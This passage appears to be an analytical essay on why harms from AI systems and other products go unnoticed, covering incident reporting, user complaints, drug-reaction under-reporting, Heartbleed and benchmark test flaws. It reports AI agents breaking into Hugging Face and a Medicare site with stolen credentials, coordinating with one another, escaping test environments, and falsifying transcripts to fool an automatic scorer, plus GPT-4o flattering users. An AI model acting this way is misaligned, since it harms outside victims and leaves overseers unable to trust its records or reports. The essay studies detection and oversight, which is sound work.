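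The Australian government has focused on the duty to report. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in October that they could choose whether to notify, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and both said they would welcome a legal requirement. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review and said they included mandatory reporting. The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is weaker, asking the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The government has not released the review's findings. A legal deadline could have shortened the 30 days OpenAI took to pass on what it knew, but not the 54 days before it found out.

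Other developers have also disclosed incidents months after they happened. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches by its models going back to April, and in September Google confirmed events from May. These dates are harder to compare with the ones in the table, because a company may have learned of an incident at any time before disclosing it.

### A hundred workers and one failed product

OpenAI and Hugging Face could trace the attack because the agents had left identifying marks, such as the stolen credentials. Many harmful consequences carry no such marks. In the discussion under his essay, Wentworth described a company where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product. The product works only if all 100 parts are right, and the company can't afford to keep rebuilding it to see what happens. One worker makes the "backup yellow connector widget" as well as he can. When the product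 fails on launch, he still doesn't know whether he did his job correctly, and finding out which parts failed would be another large and expensive project.

A short calculation shows how little he learns. Suppose each part has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the whole product fails is then $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Once it has failed, the chance that his part was wrong is

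$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99^{100}} \approx 0.016$$

Before the launch he would have put the chance at 1%, and now he puts it at 1.6%. The failure proves that somebody made a mistake, but it is almost no evidence against any particular person. If an AI had made the yellow connector, its overseers would likewise know that something had gone badly wrong but have hardly more reason than before to suspect the AI.

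If one bad part ruins the whole, as Wentworth assumes, a working product would have shown the worker that his part was right. But most organisations can absorb some mistakes, so their success doesn't show that everyone did good work.

Detailed records can make hindsight more useful. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, so they could work out which agent had found the first credentials and which had coordinated others. The company in Wentworth's example might learn as much from a good enough record of how each part was made, but somebody would still have to judge the work, which requires knowing what a correct yellow connector looks like. Someone investigating a break-in needs to know only who was allowed to be where.

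Repetition can also help, if there is a comparison group. Suppose the hospital had let the AI plan shifts for half of its 400 nurses, and that 15% of those nurses resign each year against 10% of the others. The hospital would expect 30 resignations in one group and 20 in the other. Even if both rotas were equally tiring, chance would produce a gap of ten or more in about one year out of seven, so a single year's figures would be weak evidence. Across fifty hospitals of this size, the gap would be about 500 resignations, which is far too large to be due to chance. But someone would have to set up the comparison before anyone suspected the rota, and keep half of the nurses on the old system while the new one seemed to be working well.

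Wentworth's company makes one product and has nothing to compare it with. There is also nothing to compare with a national strategy or the decision to release a new kind of AI.

### The incidents nobody found

Somebody noticed every incident described above. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which large developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from test environments or faked their results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically. Like the hospital's incident log, METR's count leaves out the cases nobody noticed, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

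The Medicare break-in shows how easily an incident can go uncounted. According to Information Age, OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Without that review, it might still be unknown. The attack on Hugging Face was probably one reason for the review, since OpenAI writes that it went back over past training and test runs as part of investigating that attack. A rise in known incidents may therefore mean that agents are behaving worse, or just that companies have started to look.

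Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the October hearing that Anthropic too had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and had found no similar cases involving Australian sites. As with a critic that reports no flaws, this is reassuring only if the search would have found most such cases.

Even close investigation leaves gaps. OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to 26 June to 13 July and to a set of agreed questions, which did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. A small fraction of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and the agents had falsified some of the rest to fool their test's automatic scorer. METR found clear evidence of falsification in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the falsifications it saw were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated ones. OpenAI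 writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

The known cases also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose that half of all incidents come to light after a month and the other half after three years. Someone who collects the known cases at the end of the first year will find only the quick ones and conclude that the average lag is one month, when it is actually about a year and a half. The incidents of 2026 are recent enough for this to matter, since any that take two years to surface will not be known until 2028.

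The victims in the known cases may also be unusual. Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an intrusion within days and reconstruct thousands of events. A small charity with an old website probably couldn't, so an agent's break-in there would be less likely to become known.

There is a way to estimate how many cases are missing if two groups search independently. Ecologists use it to count fish. If one search finds $n_1$ incidents, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same, the total is roughly

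$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a developer's review finds 20 incidents and an outside team finds 15, with five found by both. The estimated total is 60 incidents, of which the two searches together have found 30. But the estimate is too low if some incidents are too subtle for either search to detect. Both groups are also likely to start from the same logs, in which case neither will find an act that is missing from them.

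An overseer can test part of the chain more directly by staging a harmless fault and timing how long the news takes to reach her. The hospital's manager could leave a night shift unfilled in next month's draft rota and see who reports it. She would learn whether her staff catch empty shifts, but she can't stage two years of exhaustion to find out whether anyone would trace it to the rota.

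## Noticing through users' complaints

If the hospital's manager leaves a night shift unfilled as a test, she will probably hear about it from a nurse who complains. A developer can also learn of faults through complaints, without paying anyone to look for them, because users come across them while doing something else. But a developer can rarely learn much from one complaint. The fault has to affect a user, who has to recognise it and report it. Then somebody has to pool the reports, and the total has to stand out from the usual complaints about any popular product.

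Many people never recognise the fault. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth wrote that his neck had often become sore at a desk before he realised that the position of the screen made him hold his neck at an awkward angle. Until he made that connection, he had no complaint about the desk, even though he was in pain.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

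On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had checked the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model through prepared sets of test questions, generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

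The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. They couldn't name the fault or point to a conversation that proved it. OpenAI weighed their unease against favourable numbers and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

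OpenAI then watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching but does not say how much the complaints contributed.

Scale may explain part of the difference between the trial and the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Suppose one user in 100,000 recognises the flattery as a fault and publishes an example. A trial with 50,000 users would probably produce one example or none, while a release to everyone would produce about 5,000. Anyone who reads one of those conversations can see what is wrong with it, so a few good examples can be enough to show that the model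 has gone wrong.

### Three bugs behind one complaint

Anthropic took much longer to explain a run of complaints later that year. In early August 2025, some users began to report that its model Claude was giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), these reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, once the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

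| Bug | Began | What went wrong | First fix | Days until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | English answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, and code had obvious syntax errors | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September | 9 or 10 |

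A short calculation shows why the earliest reports were so easy to miss. Suppose users complain about a share $b$ of ordinary answers and a larger share $a$ of faulty ones. If a share $s$ of all answers is faulty, then

$$\text{proportional rise in complaints} = s\left(\frac{a}{b} - 1\right)$$

At first, the routing bug affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. If users complained about 1% of ordinary answers and 5% of faulty ones (both figures are invented), complaints would have risen by 3.2%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of extra traffic on a busy Monday. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers greatly increased the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected, which reached 16% in the worst hour, two days later. On the same assumptions, complaints in that hour would have been 64% above normal.

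Negative reports spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change, which seemed routine. The reports also contradicted one another. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their next request was likely to go there too, so some people got a string of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

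Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bug could spoil individual steps without changing the final score much, and the scores were also noisy. The word-selection bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on, and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

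Privacy rules also slowed the investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones users haven't reported. A user who pressed the feedback button therefore alerted engineers to a problem and made it easier for them to examine the conversation.

On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public incident notices, that it had identified the root causes. The same day, it reverted the word-selection change for another model, Opus 3, after noticing complaints that fitted the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reverted the change there as a precaution.

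The bug that put Thai characters into English answers lasted about a week, while the one that only made answers worse lasted a month. This difference is to be expected, because anyone can recognise a stray Thai word as an error. However, the comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was already investigating, or about to start, when the Thai characters appeared.

### The same complaint in 2026

The following spring users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and again Anthropic found three causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them:

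- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
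- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short, which hurt the quality of its code. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but again found them hard to separate from normal variation. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems. Employees were partly using a different product, and two unrelated internal experiments hid the forgetting bug from them. One of these experiments hid it even when they tested the public version.

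It was hard to match the complaints to the faults that caused them. Three faults, each affecting different users at different times, looked like one broad decline. The forgetting bug probably also caused complaints from users whose usage allowance was running out too fast, which someone sorting reports by topic would have filed under billing.

Anthropic made the 4 March change deliberately, after its tests showed slightly less intelligent answers but much shorter waits. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added several reminders that they could, but most kept the new default. If others had not complained, this could have been mistaken for satisfaction. Keeping the default was only weak evidence that users liked it, because people leave settings alone for many reasons.

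According to Fortune (2026), several heavy users cancelled their subscriptions, and some said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Such users may not bother to report the next fault. Yet Anthropic credits users with making the fixes possible, especially those who sent feedback from inside the program or posted examples that others could reproduce. If a hundred people write that Claude seems stupid this week, engineers have a reason to investigate, and they can start from a reproducible example.

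In all of these episodes, users could compare the AI's recent answers with better ones they remembered, so they did not have to know how good an AI's answers could be. They cannot make that comparison when a fault has been present since the product's launch.

### How much goes unreported

Medicine offers the best measurements of how many people stay silent. Doctors in many countries are supposed to report to the authorities when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). The studies compared these reports with independent estimates of how many reactions had occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

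In 2009 Elena Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues reviewed the reasons health professionals gave for not reporting adverse drug reactions. Many believed that only severe reactions were worth reporting, or felt unable to say whether the drug had caused the reaction. Some thought that one case could add nothing to medical knowledge, which is wrong, since the system works by adding up single cases. An update in 2023 found that lethargy and not knowing what to report were still among the common reasons.

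A regulator can still notice a lot when only 6% of harms are reported. If a drug harms 10,000 people, the regulator receives 600 reports, which would be alarming if the illness were otherwise rare. Reports are much less useful when the illness is common. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on the market, because a placebo-controlled trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many older patients have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect Vioxx.

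A fault in a small organisation affects fewer people, so it is more likely to go unreported if most of them stay silent. Suppose each of the thirty nurses who left because of the exhausting rota had a 6% chance of reporting the shift pattern. The manager could expect about two reports in two years, and would have a 16% chance of getting none.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said in these post-mortems what share of affected users complained. The medical figure may be a poor guide. Pressing a thumbs-down button takes less effort than filling in a form, but doctors are trained to recognise harm and have a professional duty to report it.

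### What a buyer can tell after buying

Under-reporting concerns people who could have complained, but economists have also studied faults that buyers can't recognise at all. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, from qualities she discovers only by using the product, such as the taste of tinned tuna. The first kind of goods became known as search goods and the second as experience goods.

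In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer can't assess even after normal use. Their example was removing an appendix, which is worth doing only if the appendix is diseased. The patient feels the same afterwards either way. She could pay another expert to examine the organ, but most patients take the surgeon's word for it.

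Most products have some qualities that users can judge and others that they can't. A ChatGPT user can recognise crude flattery within a few exchanges. If she asks for help with a contract, she can see at once that the draft is clear and polite, but she may never learn that one clause is unenforceable, because the two parties may never have a dispute. She will be as pleased with a bad contract as with a good one, so the developer can't use her feedback to tell them apart.

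Complaints can therefore be plentiful without revealing anything about the qualities that matter most. A developer that fixes every fault users report will steadily improve its product in the ways users can perceive. But it will learn whether the contract is sound only if a lawyer judges the work.

### One hose or two

Wentworth believes such hidden faults are normal even in household goods. His best-known example comes from *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He had searched Amazon for air conditioners and found that the top-rated new one was a single-hose portable model, rated 4.7 out of 5 stars. Only 4 of its 104 reviewers had given it one star.

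A single-hose air conditioner draws air from the room, cools part of it and uses the rest to carry heat out through the hose. Warm outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace the air blown out. A second hose solves this by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Owners feel the cool air in front of the machine and don't blame it for the warmth elsewhere in the house. Wentworth found no review that mentioned the problem, and even the one-star reviewers seemed not to know why their machine was so bad. He concluded that companies fix major problems only when they are obvious, and that waiting longer does not make them obvious.

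Christiano agreed that people can paper over problems with AI even when they have plenty of time, but he thought this example was a poor one. He estimated that the single hose loses only about 25–30% of the machine's efficiency, which many buyers might accept for the convenience. His reasoning was that each unit of exhaust air removes heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room, while the outdoor air that replaces it brings some heat back:

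$$\text{share of cooling lost} = \frac{T_{\text{outside}} - T_{\text{inside}}}{T_{\text{exhaust}} - T_{\text{inside}}}$$

With 85°F outdoors, 70°F inside and exhaust at 130°F, the loss is $15/60$, or 25%.

Wentworth owned a single-hose machine, so he arranged to test it with a second hose made of cardboard. He published the plan and both men's predictions beforehand in *Preregistration*. He would measure how much cooler the room became than the air outdoors. Wentworth was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least half, and his median guess was that the difference would double. Christiano expected an increase of 33–43%.

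*Air Conditioner Test Results &amp; Discussion* reports that both were wrong. With the fan on high, the room was 18.7°F cooler than outdoors with one hose and 22.2°F cooler with two, a 19% increase in the difference. With the fan on low, the increase was only 10%. But when Wentworth switched the machine off, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, which means much of the difference had nothing to do with the air conditioner.

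He then compared the room's temperature on the high setting with its temperature when the machine was off. The machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, which matched his guess of a doubling. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the results. Another reason for suspicion is that he took the machine-off reading in the evening, when it was cooler outdoors. Subtracting the 13.1°F from each of the other gaps roughly corrects for this, and shows two hoses cooling the room about 60% more than one on the high setting and less than 30% more on the low one.

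The results did not change Christiano's estimate of the loss, but another commenter persuaded him that humidity mattered, and he raised it to 35–40%. A loss of that size means that a second hose would improve cooling by about 54–67%. By then he and Wentworth nearly agreed on the physics. The remaining question was whether buyers would pay for a second hose if they understood the problem. Wentworth estimated that the hose would add at most $20 to the cost of a $300–500 machine, and he thought buyers would obviously pay for it.

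The people who are supposed to warn buyers were not much better than buyers at noticing the problem. The official American efficiency rating puts 80% of its weight on a test in which outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than indoor air, so hardly any heat leaks back in. Wirecutter compared single-hose and dual-hose air conditioners and found little difference, but it measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine. Christiano thought the official rating was somewhat too generous to single-hose machines but basically reasonable.

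### Good enough to buy

One engineer in the discussion of the results pointed out that the single-hose machine had worked. It had cooled the bedroom to around 66°F, colder than he would want, when it was about 86°F outdoors. He saw no reason to make the product more expensive to improve on that.

Another commenter found that only 3 of the 694 models at a large Dutch retailer had two hoses. He took this as evidence that the market suits Dutch buyers, who need cooling only a few days a year. But the count would be the same if those buyers had never noticed the difference. Better evidence came from someone who knew about two-hose machines and bought a single-hose one anyway, though he was only one buyer. A third commenter, who had worked on American efficiency rules, estimated that a second hose adds about 15% to the price and 25% to the cooling. If so, people who want little cooling would get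 better value from a smaller two-hose machine, and the popularity of single-hose ones suggests that buyers haven't compared the extra price with the extra cooling.

Wentworth acknowledged that he had picked the example because it suited his case, so even a clear win would have been weak evidence about other products. A clear loss would have counted against his general view, but the result was not clear either way. In 2024 he extended the claim to most of the goods in his house, and readers raised a more basic objection. One wrote that he didn't much care whether his refrigerator had faults he had failed to notice, unless making a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another wrote that they could tell a water bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one.

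These readers are right that a purchase only has to be better than the alternatives. Let $v$ be what a product seems to be worth to its buyer, $p$ its price and $h$ the harm from faults she never notices. She is better off buying it than doing without as long as

$$v - h > p$$

She knows $v$ and $p$, but she can't infer $h$ from being satisfied. For an air conditioner, $h$ is only some wasted electricity and a warm hallway, so she can safely ignore it. Asbestos insulation kept buildings warm and satisfied its buyers, but its fibres gave many of them fatal diseases decades later. To know which case she is in, a buyer needs information that other satisfied buyers can't supply.

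### When users like the fault

With an air conditioner, the fault at least does nothing to attract buyers. GPT-4o's flattery was a fault that many users seem to have enjoyed. In OpenAI's account, the April update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to the signals used in training. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this probably made the flattery worse. (Training towards approval is a large subject in its own right.)

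An average can hide the complaints that do arrive. Suppose that for every 1,000 answers the old version got 50 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, and the flattering one got 80 and 15. Complaints rose by half, but the favourable share of ratings also rose, from 83% to 84%. A developer that tracks only this share would release the new version, although reading the 15 complaints might reveal that several people had reported the same problem.

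The users best placed to report this fault may also be the least likely to do so. Someone whose anger the model has encouraged has just been told that the anger is justified, and may see no reason to complain. A friend who reads the conversation might be alarmed, but only the user can give feedback on it. OpenAI now plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight than quick reactions. That should help with users who tire of flattery or come to regret what it led them to do, but not with a user who left a good job on the model's encouragement and still believes the decision was wise.

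## Code that works and is still wrong

Code can have faults that users have no reason to complain about, or that no test catches. An AI's mistakes should still be easier to notice in software than in most other kinds of work, because people complain when the programs they use every day break, and a computer can easily run thousands of tests.

Suppose the hospital has an AI write the program that turns the rota into payslips. It could have any of these four faults:

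| Fault | Sign | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program crashes in any month with 31 days | No payslips | Everyone | The first such payday |
| On the night the clocks go back, it pays for the usual hours although the shift is an hour longer | A payslip that is one hour short | A few night nurses, if they add up their hours | The next payday |
| Anyone who changes the staff number in a payslip's web address can read a colleague's payslip | None in ordinary use | Whoever tries it | Perhaps never |
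| The night-shift rate appears in forty separate places in the code | A change of rate takes two weeks instead of an hour | The programmers making the change | The next pay deal, perhaps years later |

Nobody has to look for the crash, because 400 nurses will ask where their pay is. The clock-change mistake is harder to notice. A nurse might spot the missing hour in autumn, but in spring, when the clocks go forward, the same mistake pays her for an hour she didn't work, and she has less reason to report that. Tests can miss it too. If a tester picks 100 different nights of the year at random, the chance that she misses both clock changes is

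$$\frac{265}{365} \times \frac{264}{364} \approx 0.53$$

She would do better to test those two nights on purpose, but she would first have to think of them, which the program's author failed to do.

Ordinary use won't reveal the security hole, however many people use the program, because honest users open only their own payslips. The first person to find it may have a reason to keep quiet. Users won't notice the repeated pay rate either, because every payslip is correct. The programmers who spend two weeks changing the rate may think payroll software is difficult, because they have no better-designed version to compare it with.

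### Two years of Heartbleed

The best-known silent fault in software was in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted data for two-thirds of the web's servers (Los Angeles Times, 2014). In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student, wrote a feature for it called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back.

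Seggelmann's code relied on the stated length without checking it. If someone sent the word "bird" and claimed it had 500 letters, the server returned "bird" followed by the next 496 characters in its memory. Those could include passwords or the site's encryption keys. A single request could extract about 64,000 characters.

One of OpenSSL's core developers reviewed the change and also missed the error, which became known as Heartbleed. OpenSSL released the code on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google reported the error 748 days later, on 1 April 2014, and engineers at the security company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time. By then around half a million websites were vulnerable.

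Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years, but The Register (2014) suggested that perhaps only Seggelmann and his reviewer had studied it before other developers adopted it. Programmers say that "with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but that depends on how many people actually read the code, which may be far fewer than the number who could.

Ordinary use did not expose the hole because ordinary programs state the true length of their messages. Attacks were also hard to detect. In *Finding the bleeders*, the security instructor Daniel Wesemann (2014) tried to find out whether anyone had taken data from a college's server in the roughly 36 hours before its defences were in place. Heartbleed left basically no traces in the web server's log, so he had to use the firewall's records. The digital-rights group EFF asked network operators who had kept detailed records of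 old traffic to search them for malicious heartbeats. Some researchers thought attackers had used the hole at least five months before its disclosure, but others pointed out that a harmless scanning program produced the same log messages.

The clearest cases of harm came after the disclosure. The next day, for example, somebody exploited the fault to steal the social insurance numbers of 900 Canadian taxpayers. Researchers had found the fault by examining the software rather than by tracing thefts back to it, and people knew to look for thefts only after that.

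Once Mehta had found the flaw, anyone could confirm it by sending one request with a false length, and a short check was enough to fix it. Two teams found it independently at about the same time, which suggests that people who searched in the right way could find it. The same simple request would have exposed the flaw all along, but nobody reported it for two years.

### How much reviewers miss

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes. Nobody found all seven, and the average reviewer found a little over two. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better, and those who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones.

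Larissa Braz and colleagues studied a fault closer to Heartbleed in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021). They asked 146 people to review code that didn't check its input properly. Many of those who missed the fault found it once the researchers warned them about it, but 60 participants, about 41%, still couldn't. A colleague or an AI critic would have had to show them where it was.

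Reviewers in both experiments worked on unfamiliar code, so developers may do better on their own projects. But a developer doing an ordinary review usually gets no warning that there is anything to find.

### When the tests pass

Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which others can review before they merge it into the main version. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of AI programming, contains 500 problems taken from pull requests in 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and edits the code, and it succeeds if the edited code passes hidden tests.

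METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared these tests with the judgment of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. After allowing for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

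Some rejections were for untidy code or ignoring a project's conventions. Others were for breaking something else or failing to solve the original problem, which the tests were supposed to catch. An earlier and much smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found the same mixture. METR's staff examined four changes that passed all the human-written tests. One still got the main function wrong, and all four needed more work, an estimated 26 minutes on average.

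The models in the 2026 comparison had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and later models may do better. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The comparison shows that tests can miss much of what maintainers care about, although the maintainers were less consistent than the tests and turned down almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted.

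### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also be faulty. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an OpenAI model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of them, the tests required unnecessary details. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

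OpenAI recommended a newer set of problems, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have the opposite fault, with tests that check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. Engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review that relied more on AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

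Tests that are too lenient are harder to notice than tests that are too strict, because people eventually investigate when capable models keep failing a test but have no reason to investigate a pass. The audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model often failed, so it was much more likely to find strict tests than lenient ones. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, people examined only the tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could have missed lenient tests among the rest.

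A pass can occasionally be suspicious in itself. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible because their tests were flawed. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which included a detail the hidden tests required. OpenAI noticed this because it already had reason to think an honest attempt would fail; otherwise, the 31 passes would have looked like good programming.

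AI agents now write many of the tests themselves. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. When the researchers measured the changes, only 18 clearly made the software faster. For 28 of the changes, the researchers also ran the accompanying tests on the old code, and in 17 cases the tests still passed. A test that passes on both versions may be useful for other purposes, but it can't show that the change made any difference.

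People don't necessarily write better tests. *Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) found Claude's tests broadly comparable to human ones on four measures. Two of these used mutation testing, in which software makes small changes to a program and counts how many cause a test to fail. This gives a detection rate for the tests, just as planted bugs do for reviewers. But it covers only the kinds of mistake the software can introduce, so it would not reveal that nobody had considered what happens when the clocks go back.

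### Twice the code, the same share of reverts

These studies looked at individual changes, while *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a whole company. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer.

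The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a rise of 109%. Total pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
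| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

Developers often revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, even though there was much less human review. They also did not rise as a share of individual developers' pull requests after those developers started using AI.

Quality may have held up, or more faults may have got through while people noticed a smaller share of them. The drop in flags for OpenAI's Astra could likewise have meant better behaviour or less effective monitoring.

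Some of the evidence favours the reassuring explanation. A crash prompts a revert whether or not anyone reviewed the code, so many badly broken changes should have shown up as more reverts. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix within two weeks than a new feature. AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, so reviewers were not simply approving them.

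But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They treat the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that it misses some defects and gives little information about how hard the code will be to maintain.

A flat revert rate seems to be fairly good evidence about crashes, but weak evidence about the other faults in the payroll program. If an AI had written that program for the company in April 2026, the study would have ended about six months before the first short payslip. A security hole like Heartbleed could have stayed open for another year and a half after that payslip.

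This company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so others may not have changed as much. Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points across 224 organisations. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. But reviewers who do engage may work harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

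Developers may merge faulty code even when a standard tool can detect the fault. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes in which AI agents reorganised existing code. Developers merged 73.5% of these changes, including some that triggered new security scanner warnings, with no visible discussion of security.

### Saying what the code should do

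Nobody can fully test a program until someone has said what it should do. Christiano thinks it is easier to check that software is good than to write it, provided the checker can use the software, get a clear explanation of it and have the author supply good tests. Wentworth disagrees because he thinks a non-expert won't know which questions to ask, such as whether another programmer could understand the code or modify it later.

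Wentworth's claim that writing a specification takes at least as much work as writing the program holds for some programs and not for others. Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers, and call its output $y_1, \dots, y_n$. An obvious requirement is

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n$$

A program that returns only zeros would meet the requirement that its output be in order. Whoever writes the requirement must also specify that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each as often as it appeared there. The requirement is then complete and still much shorter than a fast sorting program.

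The payroll program is different because most of its complexity lies in what the hospital wants. A complete, precise statement of those requirements would have to cover nights, weekends, sick leave, bank holidays and clock changes, and would be nearly as long as the program. If the person writing it forgot clock changes, a proof that the program meets the statement would only confirm that the program makes the same mistake.

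Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise requirement, has worked well where people can state the requirement. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert, which its developers had partly proved correct, had errors in its unproven parts, but the researchers found no mistranslations in the proven parts after about six years of computing time.

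Such proofs take a lot of work. The proof for seL4, an operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of code, ran to around 200,000 lines. AI may reduce this work, but people would still have to decide whether the requirement is what they want.

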